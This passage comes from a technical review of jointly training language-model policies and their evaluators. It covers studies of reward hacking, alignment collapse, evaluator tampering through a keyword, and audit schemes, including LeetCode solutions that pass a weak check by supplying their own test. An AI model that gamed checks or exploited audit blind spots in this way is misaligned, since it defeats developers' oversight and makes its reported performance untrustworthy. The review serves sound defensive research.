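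The reported ablations of VARL vary the KL penalty, the discriminator's input and the way the two rewards combine. None removes the warm-up, the 0.8 threshold or the old samples individually, and no run used a frozen discriminator. The fall from 96% to 1% is therefore evidence for VARL as a whole, not for any part of its schedule.

### Labels from the models themselves

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on questions without an answer key, usually by treating the model's most common answer as correct. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, add a verifier to this process. The same model answers the questions and verifies the answers, with the same parameters for both roles. It first generates 64 answers per question, and the share that agree determines what happens next:

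| Share giving the most common answer | Label for the policy | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| At least 60% | The most common answer | Trains on the same label |
| 40% to 60% | The most common answer | Not used |
| Below 40% | The most common answer that the verifier accepts | Chooses the label and trains on it |

In the last case, the verifier checks each of the top five answers eight times and accepts those that pass more than half of the checks. If no answer does, the question produces no update.

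In an ablation without verifier updates, the verifier's error rate rose above 0.35 as the policy changed. Average accuracy on AIME 2025 was 9.8%, compared with 18.2% with joint updates. This is fairly direct evidence that an evaluator can become stale and that joint updating can help. But the updates also reduced the number of verdicts in the wrong format, so the verifier's mathematical judgment may have improved less than these results suggest. The most common answer, which is used here to train both the policy and the verifier, can also be wrong, as can the invented comparisons of Lang and colleagues.

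*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes R2M, which adapts a reward model for open-ended tasks. The reward model receives each response along with the policy's hidden states, the internal activations produced while the policy processes that response. After each policy update, R2M trains the reward model to widen the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored responses to each prompt. An extra loss term spreads out the scores of responses to the same prompt. To save compute, R2M updates only the scoring layer and the small component that reads the hidden states. It also phases in the hidden states gradually, so the reward model relies on its original representation early in training.

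The table compares win rates for an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on dialogue and a 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained on summarization. The dialogue win rates are adjusted for length.

| Reward model | Dialogue | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Frozen after more training on gold-labelled pairs | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Scoring layer updated on the model's own rankings | 31.0% | 66.9% |
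| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The hidden states seem to matter more than the frequent updates. When random noise replaced the hidden states, the dialogue win rate fell to 25.4%. Updating only the scoring layer on the reward model's own rankings improved dialogue results slightly but lowered summarization performance by 8 points.

R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on a held-out set of preferences from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. But those tests use a fixed dataset, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* doesn't compare proxy and gold rewards during training. The improved win rates are therefore only indirect evidence that R2M reduces exploitation.

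*The Flip Side of RLHF* criticizes pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest. If both are correct, or both wrong, the reward model still has to push their scores apart, and it may learn to do so from superficial differences. The paper's method, SAVE, gives the reward model a second output that predicts the average score for each prompt. SAVE treats responses that score above this prediction as good and those below it as bad. Early in training, it drops responses that score within a cutoff distance of the prediction, because they are the most likely to have the wrong label. It then lowers the cutoff until it uses every response, provided the prompt has at least one on each side of the prediction.

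With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter reward model on six benchmarks changed as follows:

| Training of the reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 76.0% |
| More training on existing preference data | 76.4% |
| Highest-scored against lowest-scored responses | 76.1% |
| The group's actual mean score as the dividing line | 68.6% |
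| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.5% |
| SAVE with joint updates | 77.3% |

Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of letting the policy change, which is 0.8 points. Almost two thirds of that comes from one benchmark, JudgeBench. Using the group's mean score causes a much larger drop, which shows how sensitive self-labelled training can be to a detail of the method. Neither SAVE nor R2M has an outside source that could correct a confident wrong ranking, so training can reinforce the error.

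*The Flip Side of RLHF* also used its jointly trained reward model to train a new policy from scratch. On AlpacaEval 2, the new policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 54.2%, compared with 53.3% for the policy trained alongside that reward model and 51.7% for the policy trained against the original frozen one. This suggests that a developer could use a joint run to improve an evaluator, then freeze it, audit it and train the final policy against it. Reusing an evaluator in this way worked for Ye and Benton but led to reward hacking in some of Ibarz and colleagues' games, so the new policy still needs regular checks.

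### Instability, a moving target and repeated audits

Each model in a joint run changes the data or the reward that the other learns from, and the two can oscillate. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator full stories to compare, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Training became steadier when the discriminator saw only another model's short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. Damani and colleagues say that engineering effort reduced the instability of their method but didn't eliminate it. Asghari and colleagues found that training can collapse late even with frequent updates.

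The reward curve also becomes hard to interpret, because a rising average reward could now mean that the evaluator gives higher scores to the same outputs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* presents R2M's higher rewards as a sign of more effective training, but R2M also changes the model that assigns them. To compare two points in a run, the developer should save outputs from both and score them with the same version of the evaluator.

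The most serious problem for anyone relying on a gate is that no audit stays valid for long. An evaluator audited at step 200 will have changed by step 300, and the new version might misjudge outputs that the old one scored correctly, even if the policy has hardly changed.

The developer can repeat part of the audit without new labels by keeping the labelled outputs from earlier checks, including any known exploits, and scoring them again with each new version of the evaluator. This shows whether the evaluator now misjudges outputs it used to score correctly. Finding new exploits still requires gold labels on the current policy's outputs.

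Those labels should come from a source that the evaluator's updates don't use. If the same program both trains and tests the evaluator, the test will miss any error in the program. In the arithmetic experiment by Damani and colleagues, the original test file was the independent source, and without it the hacking rate would have been unknown.

If a check fails, the developer has to restore both models, because nobody has tested an earlier policy with the latest evaluator. Each checkpoint should therefore include the policy, the evaluator's parameters and optimizer state, and any stored samples.

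## When retraining reinforces the evaluator's errors

Retraining usually uses labels on the current policy's outputs, so it can only correct errors that show up in those outputs. Features the evaluator overrates become more common in the next labelled batch, while features it underrates disappear, so annotators can't show that they like them. Errors can build up until the policy's outputs vary too little for new labels to correct the evaluator.

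This is a particular problem for comparisons. A comparison can show whether padding should be rewarded only if exactly one of the two answers is padded. When a policy pads 65% of its answers, about 455 of 1,000 random pairs meet this condition. When it pads 99%, only about 20 do. Even if the other 980 labels are all correct, they don't help the evaluator learn whether to reward padding.

### A game in which the policy moves first

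Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out what a policy would have to optimize to take this loop into account. They treat each round as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The policy moves first: its parameters $\theta$ determine the outputs that annotators label. The evaluator responds with the parameters $\phi^*(\theta)$ that minimize its training loss $L$ on those outputs. The policy's objective is its score after this response:

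$$F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)), \qquad J(\theta,\phi) = \mathbb{E}[r_\phi(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}$$

A change in $\theta$ affects $F$ in two ways, through the outputs and through the retrained evaluator, so the gradient has two terms:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}, \qquad \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\phi\,\partial\theta}$$

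The second formula follows from the fact that the gradient of $L$ with respect to $\phi$ is zero at the evaluator's minimum, whatever $\theta$ is. Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ with respect to $\phi$. Gauthier and colleagues show that following the full gradient amounts to ordinary policy training on a different reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\phi^*}(x,y) + v^\top I(x,y), \qquad I(x,y) = -H^{-1}\nabla_\phi \ell(x,y;\phi^*)$$

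The vector $I$ describes how the evaluator's parameters would shift if its training gave this output slightly more weight, and $\ell$ is the loss on a single output. The vector $v$ is the average gradient of the score with respect to $\phi$, so the added term measures whether training the evaluator on this output would raise the policy's scores overall.

A simple case shows why the added term can help. Suppose the evaluator's score is a weighted sum of features plus a constant, and training minimizes half the squared difference between the score and the gold reward $g$, with no regularization. Then $v^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\phi r = 1$ for every output, and

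$$\tilde r = r - (r - g)\,v^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\phi r = r - (r-g) = g$$

The correction turns the proxy reward into the gold reward, but computing it requires the gold reward of each output. A developer who had those rewards could train on them directly.

PPO and similar algorithms follow only the first term of the gradient, which treats the evaluator as fixed. The evaluator's next refresh may lower the scores of overrated outputs, but by then the policy has already moved towards them, and it can then move towards other overrated outputs that the labels don't cover. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure "alignment collapse".

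They also prove that the loop can get stuck permanently, even with perfect labels. In their simplified setting, an output is a list of numbers $y$, the evaluator scores it as $w^\top y$, and the policy pays a cost of $\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert y\rVert^2$. The policy's best output is $y = w/\beta$, which points in the same direction as $w$. Training the evaluator on that output changes its weights to

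$$w_{\text{new}} = \Big(1 - \lambda + \frac{\eta}{\beta}\,e\Big)\,w$$

where $e$ is the gold reward minus the score, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is a small decay. The label can make $w$ longer or shorter but can't turn it. An evaluator that starts out valuing accuracy and padding equally will always do so, because the policy never produces one without the other. Real policies sample more varied outputs, so their evaluators have some chance of learning the difference.

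### The correction in practice

Gauthier and colleagues propose foresighted policy optimization (FPO), which adds an estimate of the missing term to the policy's objective. Computing $H^{-1}$ is impractical for a large evaluator, so they replace it with the identity matrix and replace $v$ with the output's own gradient. With squared error, the correction becomes

$$-(r-g)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2$$

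This penalizes overrated outputs and favors underrated ones. The exact term doesn't always do so, because it gives a bonus to any output that would raise the evaluator's scores on average, whether or not the policy's outputs warrant higher scores.

A second version, called lookahead, uses the change in an output's score between the last two versions of the evaluator instead of $g$. If the latest update lowered the score, the method penalizes the output, on the assumption that the score is still too high.

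In the main toy experiment, the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space, and the gold reward peaked at one location. The evaluator was a neural network with two layers of 32 units. Each of the 4,000 rounds added five labelled points, and the evaluator trained on the latest 50. With ordinary training, the policy approached the peak and then drifted away, while with FPO using the known gold reward, it converged on the peak.

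Widening the evaluator's layers from 32 to 256 units also largely removed the collapse, as did keeping every old label. Keeping only the latest 500 labels didn't consistently work. Wolf and colleagues' best schedule likewise pooled the labels from all rounds. Both changes are simpler than FPO, so developers can try them first.

The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B as the policy and a small reward model in which only the final layer could change. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short responses to one prompt. Ordinary training selected the one with the highest proxy reward, while FPO added its correction before selecting. The policy then trained on the selected response, and a simulated annotator compared that response with a reference to update the reward model. Another language model judged the trained policies on 817 questions that test truthfulness:

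| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with the annotator's preferences vs. ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO vs. ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with the annotator's preferences vs. lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first comparison is unfair because that version of FPO used the annotator's preferences on all eight candidates, or 4,000 labels in the whole run, while ordinary training needed only the 500 for the selected responses. A suitable control would simply select the response the annotator liked best.

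The simulated annotator may also explain part of the gain. It was a frozen copy of the starting policy, and it preferred responses that it assigned a higher average probability per token. Using these preferences in FPO therefore favored text that was likely under the starting policy, much as a KL penalty does. No control run used an ordinary KL penalty.

Lookahead FPO avoids the extra labels, but its advantage is small. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and the two-sided value is about 0.057. Both values reflect only variation between questions, since each method was trained once. Gauthier and colleagues don't compare any of the trained policies with the starting policy, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training collapsed. All three policies scored about 49% on a test of general knowledge.

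### From a simulated annotator to people

The derivation assumes that the evaluator's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. The toy neural network violated this assumption at all 81 checkpoints that Gauthier and colleagues tested. Their simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one from the exact formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. But without strong convexity, the derivation no longer guarantees the exact formula either.

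Human labels are also noisier than the simulated ones, which gave the annotator's exact probability of preferring each response. In the experiment, the lookahead estimate had the right sign about 93% of the time. If each pair had only one yes-or-no judgment, noise would account for more of the change between two versions of the evaluator, and the estimate would probably be less reliable.

A harder problem is that the evaluator can learn the wrong thing even when people label every pair sensibly. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, deliberately trained a policy that could cause this. When a prompt contained "can you", the policy gave either a good response that mentioned "AI" or a poor response that didn't, with roughly equal probability. They then collected comparisons of its outputs.

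Human annotators preferred a response that mentioned "AI" over one that didn't in 36.05% of all pairs, and the reverse in 1.31%. Labels from GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, at 41.21% and 0.12%. When the two responses had otherwise similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" in 79.4% of pairs, so it wasn't biased towards the word. But the reward model trained on its labels preferred the one with "AI" in 76.9% of such pairs. After PPO training against that reward model, the share of responses mentioning "AI" rose from 19.4% to 100%.

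Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and the keyword into the policy, so their result shows that the failure is possible, not that it is common. They report that iterated RLHF didn't solve the problem without lowering response quality. FPO probably wouldn't help either, because it favors outputs that annotators like more than the evaluator predicts, and here those outputs tend to mention "AI". A more direct remedy is to have annotators compare pairs of outputs that differ only in the suspect feature. The policy rarely produces such pairs on its own.

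*The Flip Side of RLHF* describes the same feedback loop as an advantage. It proves that a policy that maximizes reward also produces the difficult examples from which its reward model can learn most. The proof requires that training expose the reward model's errors, that the loss be sensitive to them, and that the KL penalty not dominate. This result is compatible with the failures above because producing an overrated output helps only if its label reveals the error, and the labels that Hahm and colleagues collected hid it.

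### Evaluators that can't train a new policy

Even when a policy performs well, the evaluator it trained with may have learned little about outputs the policy no longer produces. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this as Ibarz and colleagues did, by training new policies from scratch on evaluators frozen after joint training. A known gold reward generated all the preference labels.

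One experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of labelling but kept the number of labels the same. The first policy's training totalled 1 million to 8 million steps per run. Each setting had ten runs of joint training, with five new policies trained on each resulting evaluator. Training the first policy for longer improved it but made the new policies worse.

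McKinney and colleagues attribute this effect to the labels. In the longest runs, nearly all the labelled behavior earned a high gold reward, so the evaluator was trained on few examples of how to get from bad behavior to good. A new policy behaves badly at first, so it needs that guidance. But the effect didn't appear in their experiments on small grid-like tasks.

In one of those small tasks, an agent had to stay in one of two rooms. The first policy rarely visited the other room, and some evaluators gave parts of that room very high scores by accident. Compared with their first policies, almost as many new policies did substantially worse as did better. Averaging five evaluators reduced the accidental high scores, because these differed between evaluators. Every new policy then did at least as well as its first policy, although averaging made little difference to the first policies themselves.

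Resetting the policy to its starting point after each refresh carries a similar risk. If the evaluator has trained only on the latest policy's outputs, it has no labels on outputs like those of the reset policy. A language model's starting policy is far more capable than a randomly initialized robot's, and Wolf and colleagues' restarts worked even with only the latest labels, so the risk is probably smaller for language models. Keeping some labels on the starting policy's outputs is an easy precaution.

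Later results on repaired rewards are more encouraging. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on the repaired rewards performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, though, performance got worse when the new policy trained for far more steps than the repair process used. The paper recommends using the same number of steps for repairing the reward and training the new policy.

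### Training on the policy's own majority vote

The feedback loop is tightest when it has no outside labels. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) study test-time reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where the policy's majority vote replaces the answer key. The vote is an evaluator that changes with every update.

The vote can amplify the policy's errors. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the policy chooses the correct one 40% of the time. If it samples eight answers and ties are broken at random, the vote selects the correct answer only 29% of the time, so most updates favor the wrong one. If the policy's accuracy falls to 30%, the vote is correct only 13% of the time.

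Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of training run that differed only in their labels. Runs trained on the true answers were stable. In runs trained on majority votes, performance improved at first and then fell sharply, and the votes had started becoming less accurate before the fall. In the third kind, the researchers used the true answers to find the wrong votes and ignored those problems. This prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that the wrong labels caused it, but it isn't a practical remedy because it requires the true answer to every problem.

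They then asked which problems should get a true answer if the developer can obtain only some. Their measure is the distance between the advantages computed from the true answer and those computed from the vote, $\lVert A - \tilde A\rVert_2$. If the vote is correct, the distance is 0. If five of eight outputs give the same wrong answer and three are correct, the vote reverses every advantage and the distance is 5.7. If five outputs agree on a wrong answer and none is correct, the distance is 2.8, because the vote reinforces a wrong answer but has no correct ones to suppress.

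Since this distance also depends on the true answer, their method, CARE, trains small classifiers to predict it. CARE buys true answers for the 20% of problems where it expects the vote to do most harm. It keeps the votes it considers most reliable, on 10% to 25% of the problems, and drops the rest. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests:

| Labels used | 1.7B policy | 4B policy | 8B policy |
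|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes, plus true answers for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Votes, plus true answers where the actual distance is largest (20%) | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE (20% true answers) | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Adding true answers for a random fifth of the problems made almost no difference, because the wrong votes on the rest stayed in the training data. CARE outperformed selection by the actual distance, which must be due to how it treats the problems without true answers. The other methods also did better when trained only on the problems with true answers. For a developer with few labels, dropping doubtful data may therefore matter as much as choosing what to label.

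### Auditing the outputs that exploit the evaluator most

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, also choose labels by their effect on the policy's update. They study programming tasks with two checks: a weaker one that the policy can fool, and a reliable one that takes too many resources to run on every solution. In their LeetCode experiments, the weaker check would run a test function that the policy supplies, so a wrong solution could pass by including a test that accepts it. They call such a solution a hack. The weaker check is a program, not a learned evaluator, but the policy exploits its errors in the same way.

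Their selection rule uses the number of solutions in each GRPO group that pass the cheap check:

1. Sort the groups from the fewest passes to the most, leaving out groups with none.
2. Run the reliable check on every passing solution in the first group, then the next, and so on.
3. Stop when the checks have covered a set share of all the passing solutions in the batch. If the last group doesn't fit, audit it with a probability that keeps the average cost on budget.

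This order catches the hacks that GRPO would reinforce most. If $k$ of $K$ solutions pass and the others all earn the same reward, a hack that escapes the audit has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

In a group of 16, that is 3.75 for a lone passing hack, 1.68 for one of four and 0.56 for one of twelve.

The penalty for a caught hack is just as important. Let $a$ be the reward for passing the initial check and $b$ the reward for failing it. Li and colleagues give a caught hack $2b - a$, which is as far below $b$ as $a$ is above it. On the LeetCode tasks, $a$ is 3.5 and $b$ is 0.5, so a caught hack receives −2.5. Suppose a group has four hacks and twelve failures. Without an audit, each hack scores 2.25 above the group's mean. If the audit catches all four and gives them 0.5, all 16 rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. If it gives them −2.5, each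 hack scores 2.25 below the mean, and the update discourages hacking as strongly as it would have encouraged it without the audit.

The LeetCode runs began with a 4-billion-parameter policy that was already hacking in 24% of its solutions, and lasted 40 steps. Where the table gives a range, it covers three seeds:

| Passing solutions audited | Reward for a caught hack | Hacking in the last ten steps |
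|---|---|---|
| None | none caught | 53% |
| A third, chosen at random | −2.5 | 46–56% |
| A third, in randomly ordered groups | −2.5 | 36–52% |
| A third, in groups with the fewest passes | −2.5 | near 0% in all three seeds |
| The eight groups with the fewest passes | 0.5 | 46% |
| The eight groups with the fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.04% |
| All | 0.5 | 1–21% |

Auditing the groups with the fewest passes used about half as many labels as either random method. Much of that saving came after hacking stopped, because fewer solutions then passed and the budget is a share of the passing solutions. But this method was also better at finding hacks from the start, with 55% to 63% of its checks finding one in the first five steps, compared with 44% to 46% for randomly ordered groups.

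The method needs a minimum amount of auditing. On LeetCode, auditing a fifth of the passing solutions was enough, but with a tenth, hacking stayed at 40% and 45% in two seeds. The method also didn't detectably improve accuracy on new LeetCode problems. On a second task, which used arithmetic puzzles, it came within about two percentage points of auditing every passing solution, with 28% of the labels.

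Ye and Benton found no benefit from labelling the outputs with the most variable grades, but that variation measures the judge's inconsistency rather than how strongly its errors affect the policy. They also used the labels to adjust the judge, whereas Li and colleagues used each label to correct the reward immediately and never retrained an evaluator. None of these studies tested whether labels chosen by Li and colleagues' rule would also help when retraining an evaluator.

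The rule has to be adapted for a learned evaluator, because a numerical score has no pass or fail. A natural substitute is to label the outputs with the largest positive advantages. Li and colleagues warn that a policy would learn to exploit any blind spot in the reliable check, so that check also has to be trustworthy. Selecting outputs by advantage deliberately overrepresents the evaluator's errors, so the gate still needs a separate random sample to estimate overall accuracy.
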